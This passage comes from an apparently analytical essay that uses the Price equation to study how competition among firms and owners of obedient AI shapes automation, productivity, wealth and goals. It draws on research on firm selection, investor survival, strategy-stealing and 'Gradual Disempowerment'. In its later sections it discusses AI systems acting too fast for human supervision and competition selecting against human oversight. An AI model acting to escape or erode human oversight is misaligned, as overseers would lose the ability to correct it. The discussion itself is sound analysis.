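Here s is the saving of 70 dollars, ℓ is the lost sales of 35 dollars, ᾱ is the average fraction automated across the industry, and k sets how fast the fitting cost rises. If k is 100 dollars, each further percentage point automated adds a dollar to the cost of automating the next job. A firm acting alone keeps automating until that cost reaches 70 − 5 = 65 dollars. Firms acting together would count the full loss of sales and stop at 70 − 35 = 35 dollars.

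| | Jobs automated | Change in daily profit per job | Workers' total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| Firms act together | 35% | +$6.13 | 75.5% |
| Each firm acts alone | 65% | +$1.63 | 54.5% |

Owners and workers both do worse when each firm acts alone than when firms act together. Foresight doesn't help, because 65 percent is the most profitable level for each firm whatever the others do.

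An agreement among some of the firms helps only a little. If four of the seven maximise their joint profit, they automate 50 percent of their jobs. Each then gains 2.75 dollars per job, compared with 1.63 without the agreement. But the three outsiders gain 4.63 dollars each, and a member that secretly went back to 65 percent would gain 3.88. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that firms can't easily observe how much their rivals automate and automation is hard to reverse, so punishment comes too late to undo a breach.

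This is a conflict between the firm and the group, as in the insurer example, but it results from rational choice. The firms are identical and choose once, and none grows, fails or copies another. So in the Price equation for firms, the selection term is zero and the whole rise in automation is in the transmission term.

Under the same profit formula, selection could make matters slightly worse. Suppose six firms automate 65 percent and the seventh automates 70. The seventh firm's profit falls from 1.63 dollars per job to 1.50, so a firm that cared only about its own profit would stay at 65. But its rivals' profits fall further, to 1.38 dollars. If firms grow in proportion to their profits, the seventh will outgrow the others, so selection on relative growth favours 70 percent.

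The results depend on displaced workers losing income. If they moved to better-paid jobs, each firm's automation would increase its rivals' sales, and firms would automate too little. The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas later relax this assumption and find that the problem shrinks but does not generally disappear. There is little sign so far of automation on this scale. They report that US employers announced more than a million job cuts in 2025 and cited AI in about 55,000 of them.

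The proposed remedy is a tax on each automated job equal to the sales that rival firms lose because of it. In the example, the tax would be 30 dollars a day, and each firm would then choose 35 percent on its own. A government can impose this tax because it can demand records and punish evasion, which a voluntary alliance can't do. In group selection terms, the tax is a form of policing. If the firms sold mainly to foreigners, though, a nation that imposed the tax alone would bear the cost of restraint while other nations shared the benefit, and the same conflict would reappear between nations.

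### Agreements to slow down AI development

AI companies that agreed to develop more slowly would face the same difficulty as the four firms, because they too would be giving up growth on purpose. Suppose three companies with 60 percent of all computing power agree to grow by a factor of 1.3 a year, while the rest grow by 1.5. After four years, the members' share would fall to 46 percent. Selection would work against the agreement unless it included all the important competitors, slowed the outsiders' growth, or protected its members from losses that the outsiders suffered.

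Anthropic's February 2026 promise falls far short of such an agreement because it commits only Anthropic, which can revise it. The company promised to delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead, or if every relevant competitor had strong safeguards that Anthropic could not yet match. Abandoning the promise would probably harm mainly Anthropic's reputation.

A company with a clear lead can slow down without falling behind, but only until a rival catches up. The condition about competitors comes closer to a coalition, because it makes each company's restraint depend on what the others do. If every company slowed down only when the others did, they might all slow down or all wait for someone else to start. Similarly, in the competitive game in Paris, it was stable for everyone to contribute the full amount or for everyone to contribute nothing.

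Laws that require companies to publish safety frameworks, like those in California, New York and the European Union, bind companies that would never have joined a voluntary agreement. The laws also make it easier to see what rivals have promised. But a company can publish a framework and still develop its models as fast as before.

A government could enforce a limit on the companies under its laws, which would make its AI industry act more like a single competitor. No similar authority exists over governments. The few states with leading AI companies would each get back a large share of the benefit of avoiding a disaster, so restraint may be in their own interest, as it was for a unit in the four-unit firm. They would still need to check on one another, and obedient AI wouldn't by itself make that easier, because a state's AI would disclose or conceal its work as the state instructed.

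## What do data on firms show about change within them and selection between them?

Economists have calculated both terms of the Price equation for real firms, though usually under other names and for a single trait, productivity. A firm's labour productivity is the value it adds to the materials and services it buys, divided by the number of people it employs. An industry's average productivity can rise because its firms improve, because the more productive firms grow faster than the others, or because firms open and close.

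### Splitting productivity growth

The usual method has a term for each of these. Write q for a firm's share of all workers, z for its productivity and z̄ for the average at the start, with a prime for the later date:

Δz̄ = Σ(q′ − q)(z − z̄) + Σq′Δz + Σq′(z′ − z̄) − Σq(z − z̄)

The first sum is selection and the second is learning, and both cover only firms that exist at both dates. The third sum covers firms that open between those dates, and the last covers firms that close.

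Suppose three bakeries employ 100 people. One of them closes, and a new one opens.

| Bakery | Workers at start | Value added per worker at start | Workers at end | Value added per worker at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quill | 50 | $60,000 | 60 | $65,000 |
| Rowan | 30 | $50,000 | 30 | $50,000 |
| Selby | 20 | $30,000 | 0 | – |
| Tarn | 0 | – | 10 | $40,000 |

Average productivity rises by $7,000, from $51,000 to $58,000. Quill's larger share of the workers adds $900, and its improvement adds $3,000. Selby's closure adds $4,200, because Selby was far below the average. Tarn is also below the average, so its arrival lowers the average by $1,100.

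Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan introduced the most common version of this method in 1998. They divide learning into two parts. The within part, $2,500, is Quill's improvement multiplied by its starting share. The cross part, $500, comes from Quill improving and growing at the same time. *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth* (Holm, 2014) shows that, apart from this split, the method is the Price equation with entry and exit added.

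Economists report exit separately, but the Price equation counts it as selection. Adding Selby's $4,200 to Quill's $900 gives $5,100, the same total as the Price equation with Frank's adjustment for newcomers. A study that reports weak selection among surviving firms may therefore omit most of the selection.

### Manufacturing firms in four countries

Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, applied a similar method to 36,144 manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees. The data run from 2000 to 2007, or from 2001 for Germany. They split the cross part equally between change within firms and shifts between them. They left out entry and exit because they couldn't distinguish a firm's closure from a gap in the records.

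They also tested how much of the variation in firms' sales growth could be explained by productivity. The table gives the median of 22 industries in each country, so the first two columns may not add up to exactly 100 percent.

| Country | Productivity growth from change within firms | Productivity growth from shifts between firms | Variation in sales growth explained by productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
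| France | 90% | 10% | 18% |
| Germany | 101% | −1% | 17% |
| UK | 94% | 6% | 14% |
| US | 92% | 9% | 14% |

Selection was no stronger in the UK and the US, whose markets are supposed to be freer, than in France and Germany. It varied a great deal between industries, but the pattern differed from country to country. In computers and electronics, shifts between firms accounted for 51 percent of productivity growth in the UK and −3 percent in Germany. In textiles, they accounted for 57 percent in France, but their contribution was negative in the other three countries.

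An earlier study of French and Italian manufacturers by Giulio Bottazzi and colleagues had found that productivity explained only about 3 to 5 percent of the variation in growth. Its method left out each firm's average productivity over the period. If one firm is always more productive than another and always grows faster, Bottazzi and colleagues' method counts the difference in growth as an effect of unidentified features of the firms. Dosi and colleagues counted that difference as an effect of productivity and also included the previous year's productivity.

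Even so, firms' growth was related more to changes in their productivity than to its level. When Dosi and colleagues separated the two, levels explained 2 percent or less of the variation in growth in the median industry of each country, while changes explained 12 to 18 percent. In the Price equation, selection depends on the trait at the start of the period, so a firm that improves and grows in the same year contributes mainly to the transmission term. Part of the link between rising productivity and growth may also be arithmetic, because a large order filled without hiring anyone raises both a firm's sales and its value added per worker.

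Dosi and colleagues suspect that the industry categories they use are too broad. A Fiat 500 doesn't compete with a Ferrari, so the difference in productivity between the two makers poorly predicts which will gain customers. But either maker could gain customers within its own segment by improving.

Selection seemed somewhat stronger among firms with fewer than 250 employees. In 18 of 20 British industries, shifts between firms accounted for a larger share of small firms' contribution to productivity growth than of large firms'.

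### Danish firms and industries

Holm used records of Danish firms with the equivalent of at least eight full-time staff. These firms accounted for more than 90 percent of private-sector employment in the 1990s and about 80 percent in the 2000s. He applied the Price equation at two levels, first to industries and then to the firms in each industry. All the contributions below are in percentage points.

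| | 1992–1999 | 2000–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Total productivity growth | 3.42 | 22.61 |
| Selection between industries | −0.76 | +3.34 |
| Selection between firms in the same industry | +2.19 | +4.86 |
| Learning | −0.22 | +6.89 |
| Entry | +1.18 | +6.28 |
| Exit | +1.03 | +1.23 |
| Selection between firms if industries are ignored | +1.81 | +8.11 |

In the 1990s, Danish workers moved from manufacturing into services and construction, where value added per worker tends to be lower. Suppose a shop adds $45,000 per worker, while the average shop adds $40,000 and the average Danish firm $50,000. If the shop hires former factory workers, a one-level calculation, which leaves out industries, counts its growth as negative selection because the shop is below the national average. A two-level calculation counts the shop's growth as positive selection among shops and the shift from factories to shops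 as negative selection between industries. The one-level calculation therefore understated selection between firms, giving 1.81 points instead of 2.19.

In the 2000s, leaving out industries had the opposite effect. Furniture making, which has low productivity, shrank, while the highly productive pharmaceutical industry grew. The one-level calculation counted such shifts as selection between firms, which came to 8.11 points instead of 4.86.

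Percentages of total growth can be misleading. Selection between firms in the same industry added about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the first period and about 0.5 in the second. Its share of total growth fell from 64 percent to 22 percent only because total growth rose much more. From 1993 to 1997, when productivity grew by just 0.81 percent in all, selection between firms came to 231 percent of the total.

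### Choosing a size measure and a time span

In most of the studies that Holm reviewed, selection contributed little. In one exception, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found that selection accounted for 85 percent of the change in labour productivity in American manufacturing from 1977 to 1982 when they measured a plant's size by hours worked. They generally found little selection when they measured size by sales, compared years a decade apart, or used total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital together.

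Whether selection raises or lowers average productivity can depend on how we measure firm size. Suppose two translation agencies each employ 100 people. One adds $100,000 of value per worker, and the other adds $60,000. Over a year, the more productive agency uses AI to raise its total value added from $10 million to $12 million while cutting its staff to 80. The other doesn't change. If we measure size by staff, the more productive agency's share falls from 50 to 44 percent, and selection lowers average productivity by about $2,200. If we measure size by value added, its share rises from 62.5 to 66.7 percent, and selection raises the average by about $1,700.

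Holm prefers to count workers when studying labour productivity, partly because it is hard to establish which firms compete for the same customers. But money or computing power would be a better measure for a study of who gains control of resources through AI, since a firm can gain both while its staff shrinks.

Measured selection tends to be stronger over shorter periods. When Holm treated 2000 to 2008 as a single period, selection between Danish firms in the same industry contributed 4.76 points of the 16.80 percent growth in productivity. When he divided the same years into eight one-year periods and added up the results, it contributed 17.19 points, more than the total growth. The contribution of learning fell from 4.88 points to −3.67, and that of entry fell from 4.92 to −1.07.

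Holm's explanation is that a firm's productivity in 2000 poorly predicts its growth in 2007, whereas the yearly calculation uses a new productivity figure each year. Entry looks better over a long period because weak newcomers have closed by the end of it, so the calculation counts only the survivors.

Temporary fluctuations might also inflate the yearly figures. Suppose two firms with 100 jobs each both add 10 million dollars of value a year, but one has 20 vacancies in the first year and so appears 25 percent more productive. When it fills the vacancies, its share of workers grows and its productivity falls back. The calculation then gives positive selection and negative learning, although neither firm became better or worse at its work. Dosi and colleagues' method uses the average of the two years' productivity, which would halve the false selection in this example. This may be one reason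 they found less selection than Holm did.

The state of the economy seems to matter too. Measured year by year, selection between Danish firms in the same industry contributed about 3.9 points a year during the slump of 2000 to 2003 and about 1.1 points a year from 2003 to 2010. Holm had expected selection to be stronger when resources were scarce, but he calls his conclusions about the business cycle somewhat speculative.

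A decomposition can also show strong selection when a regression shows almost none. Between 2007 and 2010, the correlation between a Danish firm's initial productivity and its growth was only 0.03, yet selection accounted for 83 percent of the change in average productivity in the one-level calculation. The selection term is the slope of growth on productivity multiplied by the variance of productivity, and productivity varies widely between firms. In Dosi and colleagues' British data, a firm one standard deviation above its industry's average was typically more than three times as productive as a firm one standard deviation below it. When firms differ that much, even a slight tendency for more productive firms to grow faster can change the average substantially.

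### Efficiency, profit and growth

Most of these studies measure productivity in money, which mixes efficiency with price. Suppose one ice company produces 120 tonnes per worker and charges $50 a tonne, while another produces 100 tonnes per worker and charges $65. The first is more efficient, but the second appears more productive because it brings in $6,500 per worker, compared with $6,000 for the first.

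In 2008, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, separated efficiency from demand by studying industries in which they could observe both quantities and prices. Producers with higher physical productivity tended to charge lower prices, while those with higher productivity measured in revenue tended to charge more. Efficiency and demand each affected survival, and earlier work had understated both effects by mixing them. Young producers also charged less than established ones, so revenue-based measures had understated their efficiency.

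Profit depends on demand as well as efficiency, so an inefficient producer can survive if its customers will pay more. Markets therefore seem to select for profitability rather than physical efficiency alone.

But profitable firms do not necessarily grow. A firm that earns 20 percent a year on its capital and reinvests a quarter of the profit grows by 5 percent, while one that earns 10 percent and reinvests all of it grows by 10 percent. Holm and colleagues point out that when more profitable firms don't invest more, the firm with the lowest costs need not grow fastest. Growth can also reduce profits, because a firm that needs many new employees may have to offer higher wages. A firm that expands by renting computing power might similarly face a rising price of computing.

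The link between profit and growth also looks weak in data on new firms. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, followed independent American businesses founded in 2004 for their first eight years. Profitability had a negligible effect on growth and no significant effect on survival. More productive firms were more likely to survive, though productivity explained only a modest part of the differences in survival. Growth was more strongly associated with changes in productivity than with its level, as it was among the established manufacturers.

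If profitability helps producers survive but hardly affects how fast they grow, a market could remove owners who lose money without favouring those who earn the most. An owner would then need enough profit to stay in business, but could use any further profit as it liked without soon losing its place in the market. The evidence is mixed, since profitability did not predict survival among the new American firms.

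### Firms that adopt AI

According to *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of data on AI use in organisations, Babina and colleagues found that American firms that invested in AI between 2010 and 2018 grew faster than those that didn't, mainly by introducing new products. The growth was concentrated among larger firms. In China, Lu, Phillips and Yang found that AI made industries more concentrated between 2010 and 2020, while cloud computing made them less so.

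The American pattern may have changed since then. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, estimate how much each American industry uses AI from the share of its job advertisements that ask for AI skills. Between 2010 and 2018, in industries where this share grew by one standard deviation more, the leading firm's share of sales rose by about 8 percentage points more. Between 2019 and 2025, the difference was about 0.1 points and was not statistically significant.

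Firooz and colleagues explain the change with a model in which firms pay a fixed cost to adopt AI. At first, only large firms find this worthwhile, and they expand as AI improves. Once AI is cheap enough, smaller firms adopt it too and win back customers. In the model, concentration peaks when about 15 percent of firms use AI. The researchers put current American adoption at about 18 percent, so they expect concentration to fall. But the paper is a draft, and its sales data cover mainly publicly traded companies.

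Evidence on productivity is also mixed. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds no significant association between AI adoption and revenue per employee at large American companies from 2016 to 2025. Deep adoption was rare for most of that time, rising from 1 percent in 2022 to 5.7 percent in 2025. In contrast, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) finds that American firms with broader AI use perform better.

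Estimates of how many firms use AI differ widely. Bonney and colleagues found that 18 percent of American firms used it in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and put the figure at around 70 percent. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, warns that measures of AI use capture different things and can lead to different conclusions.

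Yotzov and colleagues also report that firms that use AI tend to be younger and more productive. Such firms might have grown faster anyway, so their growth is weak evidence that AI helped them. The executives reported little impact from AI over the previous three years.

None of these studies divides the effects of AI into change within firms and selection between them, and no other study seems to. To do so, researchers would need to follow the same firms over time and record when each one adopted AI, how its resources changed, and whether it closed or was sold. The simplest trait to study would be AI use itself. The share of the economy made up of firms that use AI can rise because existing firms adopt it, firms that already use it grow faster, or new firms start out with it.

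A rough calculation suggests that AI is currently spreading mainly through adoption by existing firms. In Bonney and colleagues' survey, the firms that used AI employed 32 percent of workers. If employment at those firms grew by five percentage points a year more than at others, selection would raise their share of workers by about 1.1 points in a year. The survey also pointed to an increase in the share of firms using AI from 18 to 22 percent within six months. Although the first increase is in a share of workers and the second in a share of firms, the gap is large enough to support the rough comparison. If we count firms, adoption belongs in the transmission term.

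Employment could also be a misleading measure of growth here. Bonney and colleagues found that firms that deployed AI across business functions and invested in it tended to reduce employment, though only 2 percent of AI-using firms reported cutting staff because of it. If such a firm served more customers with fewer people, a calculation weighted by employment would show it shrinking.

### Productivity, owners' aims and AI-run firms

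Owners of equally productive firms can have different aims. One haulier could spend its profits on new trucks and another on a clinic. Selection on the share of profits that owners reinvest could be strong even if selection on productivity is weak, because each trait has its own covariance with growth.

Differences in aims may account for some of the variation in growth that productivity doesn't explain. In Dosi and colleagues' regressions, lasting but unidentified differences between firms explained from about a quarter of the variation in growth in France and the UK to almost half in Germany, more than productivity did. Dosi and colleagues suggest that some firms may be satisfied with less growth. But these differences could also reflect a firm's products, its finances or a good location, and the data can't separate these explanations.

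These figures also don't show changes of ownership, because the calculation treats a firm as the same competitor after its founder sells it.

Firms run mostly by AI could disappear from such data. If a Danish firm cut its staff from 12 to five while doubling its output, Holm's method would count it as an exit, because it leaves out firms with fewer than eight full-time staff. Dosi and colleagues' minimum of 20 employees would exclude even more firms.

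Selection may be stronger or weaker among firms that rely on AI than it was among firms in the past. Faster expansion could strengthen the link between productivity and growth, but using the same AI models could make firms more alike in productivity. If AI halved the standard deviation of productivity across firms, the variance would fall to a quarter, and growth would have to rise four times as steeply with productivity to keep the selection term the same.

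## Does selection among owners favour some goals over others?

The haulier who buys trucks and the one who pays for a clinic have different goals. A goal can be the trait in the Price equation, for example the share of her wealth that an owner eventually wants to spend on hospitals. Selection among owners then acts on that goal if it covaries with growth once obedient AI carries out the owner's wishes.

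An owner's goal affects growth only through what she does about it, such as how much she spends each year or which profitable methods she refuses to use. If owners with different goals behaved alike in these respects, the covariance between goal and growth would be zero except by chance.

### The same plan for different ends

Upton wants to build hospitals, and Vance wants a fleet of racing yachts. Each has 100 million dollars, which is too little for either plan, so both begin by trying to get richer. They rent the same AI and tell it to invest the money and keep the money under their control. Thirty years later they have equal fortunes, and they only then start spending them, Upton on hospitals and Vance on yachts.

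The alignment researcher Paul Christiano stated a general form of this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an AI system with its own goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much "flexible influence". Flexible influence is influence that can be used later for many purposes, such as money or computing power. The same reasoning applies to two people who both have obedient AI. Christiano offered the assumption as a premise for other arguments and did not claim to have shown that it was true.

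In the comments on the post, the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that obeying people conflicts with competing well, because people make mistakes and an AI that respects their mistakes will do worse than one that works out what they really want and plans for it. Christiano answered that he meant an AI whose owner asks it to make money and to ensure that the owner stays in control of the profits, not one that acts on a hunch about car companies. Wei Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing had described AI that served much narrower wishes, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday.

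How much an owner delegates to the AI affects growth. If Upton dictates every investment while Vance leaves them all to his AI, Vance will probably grow faster. But this would be selection on goals only if people who want hospitals were generally less willing to delegate than people who want yachts.

Some exceptions remain even if every AI serves its owner's broader wishes. Christiano worried that people might not understand or care about the long-term future, and that AI would give them new opportunities to ruin it. He also feared that people would give their resources to an AI with other goals because it seemed a good idea at the time. They can't make that mistake if every AI is obedient, but an owner can still leave a fortune to a reckless heir.

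Wei Dai pointed out that the assumption also helps only if people can later use their influence to get what they want. Upton can wait until 2080 to build a hospital, but she can't wait that long to save a language whose last speakers are now in their eighties, however rich she becomes.

### Spending now or later

Christiano accepted that people who care less about the long term will have less influence over it, but he thought this might be only a one-time loss. Suppose Upton and Vance each have 100 million dollars. Upton immediately spends 40 million on a clinic and invests the rest exactly as Vance invests all of his money. Her share of their combined wealth falls from 50 percent to 37.5 percent and stays there.

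Upton's loss compounds if she keeps spending. Suppose both earn the same return, but Vance reinvests 98 percent of his wealth each year and Upton, who has new patients to treat, reinvests 95 percent. Vance's wealth therefore grows relative to Upton's by a factor of 0.98/0.95, or about 1.032, every year. If they start with equal wealth, after 50 years he has about 4.7 times as much as she does, or 83 percent of their combined wealth. This share is the same whatever the return.

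It does affect what they can buy. If assets earn 10 percent a year, Upton's 100 million dollars grows to about 900 million, so she can treat far more patients than when she started. Vance has almost 4.3 billion. From the 31st year, he also spends more each year than she does, because 2 percent of his fortune is then more than 5 percent of hers.

Selection in this example favours waiting. If Upton were content to build all her hospitals a century from now, she could reinvest as much as Vance. But people who are ill now can't wait a century, so the wealth of owners who care about them will tend to grow more slowly. An owner who wants wealth for its own sake and never spends any of it has the greatest advantage.

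### The price of scruples

Owners' wealth may also grow more slowly because they refuse to use certain methods. One owner might insist that a person approve every dismissal, and another might refuse to let a factory poison a river even though the law allows it. The table starts with two owners of equal wealth, one of whom has a scruple that slows growth.

| Growth lost to the scruple each year | Scrupulous owner's share after 10 years | After 50 years |
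|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| 1% | 47.5% | 37.7% |
| 3% | 42.4% | 17.9% |
| 5% | 37.4% | 7.1% |

Faster AI could increase the proportion of decision time spent on human review. An hour of review adds about 4 percent to the time if an AI takes a day to prepare a decision, but takes up almost all of the time if the AI needs only a minute.

Scruples can also help an owner compete. An owner who poisons a river may lose customers, and a firm with a reputation for careful review may win contracts that a faster rival can't. The sign of the covariance between scruples and competitive success therefore depends on whether those who benefit from an owner's restraint can notice and reward it.

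### Which investors survive in a market?

Economists have worked out the effects of saving and judgement most fully for investors who trade with one another. In 1950, Armen Alchian argued that firms that make profits survive in the market, whatever reasoning led to those profits. Milton Friedman later used a similar argument to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) trace how later theorists tested such claims, and repeat Alchian's warning that success is relative, since somebody wins a race even if all the runners are slow.

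Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, considered investors who are equally patient and decide for themselves how much to save. The ones who predict accurately prosper most, and the market drives out the others. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the analysis to investors who differ in patience. They assumed complete markets, in which people can buy a claim that pays out in any possible future event. An investor's survival then depends only on patience and beliefs. In the simplest case, where each year's chances are the same and beliefs stay fixed, the result takes the form of an index:

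survival index = ln β − I

The discount factor β measures patience. An investor with a β of 0.95 values a benefit next year at 95 percent of the same benefit now. The term I measures how far the investor's beliefs are from the truth. It is the average, weighted by the true probabilities, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the believed one. It is zero when the investor's beliefs are correct. Investors whose index is below the highest eventually lose everything.

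Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and three investors disagree about the odds.

| Investor | Discount factor | Believed chance of a good year | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but impatient | 0.95 | 50% | −0.051 |
| Patient and slightly optimistic | 0.98 | 60% | −0.041 |
| Patient and very optimistic | 0.98 | 70% | −0.107 |

The slightly optimistic investor ends up with all the wealth, because patience makes up for the error. In a common version of the model, where satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending, investors reinvest a fraction of their wealth equal to their discount factor. Vance and Upton would then have discount factors of 0.98 and 0.95.

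The index contains nothing about attitude to risk. In a complete market, any two investors trade until the following ratio is the same in every possible future:

β₁ᵗp₁u₁′ / β₂ᵗp₂u₂′ = constant

Here t is the number of years, p is the probability each investor gave to the events so far, and u′ is how much each would value a little more consumption. If the first investor is less patient or less accurate, β₁ᵗp₁ shrinks towards zero relative to β₂ᵗp₂. The ratio can then stay constant only if u₁′ grows without limit relative to u₂′. When total consumption has an upper bound, this requires the first investor's consumption to fall towards zero. Attitude to risk affects the shape of u, and so how fast consumption falls, but can't prevent the fall.

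Bold investors can earn higher average returns and still lose money over time. Suppose a bet doubles an investor's money in a good year and loses 60 percent of it in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. The average return is 20 percent, but one good year and one bad year turn 100 dollars into 80. If 1,000 owners with the same goal each made this bet independently, their combined wealth would grow by about 20 percent in the first year. A goal that many owners share can therefore gain resources for a time, even though the typical owner who holds it would eventually lose almost everything by repeating the bet.

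The result about risk also needs an economy that doesn't grow without limit. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studied a growing economy and found that survival depends on risk aversion as well as patience and accuracy. In the usual model of preferences, people who are more averse to risk also want smoother spending over time, so they have less reason to save if they expect to be richer later. Even slight differences in preferences can let an investor with badly wrong beliefs take over the market. Borovička found that investors with distorted beliefs can also survive or even dominate if a model separates risk aversion from the wish for smooth spending, as the QuantEcon lecture *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* explains.

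Selection can also fail to favour correct beliefs when markets are incomplete. Blume and Easley describe optimists who bid up the price of an asset until investors with correct beliefs see little point in saving. Spending more now is the best choice for those investors, but it shrinks their share of wealth towards zero. Owners of AI trade in incomplete markets, because nobody sells full insurance against a rival's breakthrough or a government's seizure of a data centre.

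These results fit the strategy-stealing assumption fairly well. Whether an investor wants hospitals or yachts affects the index only through patience. Obedient AI could also give all owners equally good forecasts, leaving patience as the main difference between them. But selection may be very slow. Suppose two equally patient investors each start with half the wealth, and one believes the chance of a good year is 50 percent while the other believes it is 60 percent. Whichever is right will typically need more than a century to hold 90 percent of the wealth. Yan likewise found selection on beliefs "excessively slow" when he used realistic numbers.

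Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, deliberately leave out imitation. They argue that people in advanced financial markets trade much faster than they learn from one another, but that people in a slow market, such as housing in Ithaca, New York, may learn faster than they trade. Owners of AI may be more like the people in the housing market. Upton could copy Vance's entire investment plan in a day, whereas a lead from saving takes decades to build.

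Selection among firms may even work against their owners. Dutta and Radner modelled firms that maximise the value of the dividends they expect to pay. Such a firm keeps only a limited reserve, so in the model a long enough run of bad years is almost certain to bankrupt it eventually. Firms that hold back more money have a chance of lasting indefinitely. An obedient AI would pay the dividends its owners asked for, so the surviving firms would mostly be those whose owners asked for less.

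### Selection against human involvement

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers everyone who might lose influence to AI, including people who own very little. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people's work. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. If AI does the work, institutions can grow without keeping people healthy, educated or content.

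Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage, and decision-makers who resist replacing people to eventually lose out to those who don't. In the Price equation, this is a negative covariance between human involvement and growth.

The claim is clearest for firms, because a firm that waits for human approval can lose customers to one that doesn't. But much of the process Kulveit and colleagues describe would happen without selection. A manager may cut staff after seeing what happened to a rival. Students may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which gives firms another reason to use AI. A government that collects most of its taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, even if it competes with no other government. All these changes belong in the transmission term, whether the competitors are firms, people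 or states.

Selection among owners can work against human involvement without working against caring about people. Upton could replace all her staff with AI, grow as fast as Vance and give the staff a pension. Employing people is one way of helping them, and an owner can switch to another way when employing them becomes expensive.

Most people, though, own little besides their ability to work. Suppose workers receive 60 of every 100 dollars of income and save 5 percent of it, while owners of capital receive the other 40 and save half. Workers then save 3 of the 23 dollars that become new capital, or 13 percent. If workers' income falls to 10 dollars and owners receive the other 90, workers save 50 cents of the 45.50 dollars of new capital, or about 1 percent. This selection favours people who have capital, so it changes which goals control resources only if those people want different things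 from people without capital.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live better than today, but their share of economic influence shrinks, as Upton's did. In absolute disempowerment, competition from AI for land and energy makes necessities too expensive for many people. Both could happen with obedient AI, since an owner may order the AI to buy the land.

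Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to lose power to AI systems, which may act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise. Obedience would limit this danger for owners, but not for everyone else. They imagine an economy devoted almost entirely to building computers and running calculations that serve no human purpose. This could happen even if no AI wanted it. If the owners who reinvest most keep increasing their share of the economy, more and more of it will go into building capacity to build further capacity, much as in Ely and Szentes's economy without consumption.

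### Does competition produce recognisable values?

If competition favours whatever grows, it might eventually remove every goal except growth. The essayist Scott Alexander described this danger in "Meditations on Moloch". In a talk in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that nature gives reason to doubt this outcome. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest.

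In frequency-dependent selection, a type's advantage shrinks as it becomes common because others adapt to counter it. The same could happen among owners. If nearly all of them ran their companies for quick profit, a hospital that needed a supplier for the next 20 years would have few to choose from, and an owner who wanted their company to last that long could charge the hospital more. The covariance between patience and profit would then depend on how many owners were already patient.

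Millidge also argued that human values came from competition. People who cooperate do better than people who fight each other, so evolution favoured affection, which holds groups together, and anger, which leads people to punish cheats. He thinks competing AIs might develop something similar if they have roughly equal power, can gain from trade, and remember how others have behaved.

Several people who replied to the transcript doubted that such values would be worth much. One commenter distinguished people who care about a friend for the friend's own sake from people who act like a friend because it benefits them, and who will betray an ally as soon as betrayal benefits them more. Another said that corporations have reputations and keep agreements, but a world with only corporations would be dead. A third said that competition may have made humans kind to others of similar power, but has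 done little for other animals.

Millidge conceded much of this. He said that competition produced goodness in human evolution but doesn't always do so, and that the resulting cooperation need not include people.

Obedient AI strengthens the objection about friendship. A dishonest shopkeeper finds it hard to seem honest with every customer for 30 years, so honest people have had some advantage in business. But an owner who cares nothing for customers can tell an obedient AI to treat every one of them well for as long as that is profitable. Good treatment may still spread, but it will no longer give an advantage to owners who sincerely want it. This reverses the strategy-stealing assumption, because the selfish owner copies the kind one.

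Millidge also asked why no ancient empire grew to cover the world. A pharaoh had to send generals to conquer new land, and a general might decide to become pharaoh himself. Millidge thinks an AI that could send a copy of itself would avoid this problem. An owner of obedient AI would have much the same advantage, since none of the AIs would try to take the owner's place. If large owners no longer lost control of their subordinates, a lead in growth could last longer, and the diversity Millidge expects could be harder to maintain.

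### When goals outlive their owners

Goals have usually been hard to pass on because founders die, heirs sell the company, and trustees reinterpret a charity's purpose. If the law allowed it, an obedient AI could follow a dead founder's instructions for centuries and explain to each new trustee exactly what the founder had wanted. That would shrink the transmission term in the Price equation, but owners would still grow at different rates.

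Preserving goals could even increase the effect of selection, because differences in growth would have longer to accumulate. Suppose an economy has two groups of owners with equal total wealth, and one group reinvests 98 percent of its wealth each year while the other reinvests 95 percent. If habits never change, the more frugal group holds 96 percent of the wealth after 100 years. Now suppose that every 25 years, a quarter of each group's wealth passes to heirs with the other group's habits. The frugal group's share then reaches only 80 percent just before the fourth succession, in year 100, and drops to 65 percent right after it. After that, it keeps moving between roughly those levels.

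Owners who want to keep their goals can also behave like the most competitive owners for as long as necessary and spend the proceeds on those goals afterwards. This frees their goals from competition only if they can be sure, without spending time or money on checks, that every future manager, heir and AI will want the same things. Owners who don't mind who inherits can skip those checks and adopt each new system on the day it appears.

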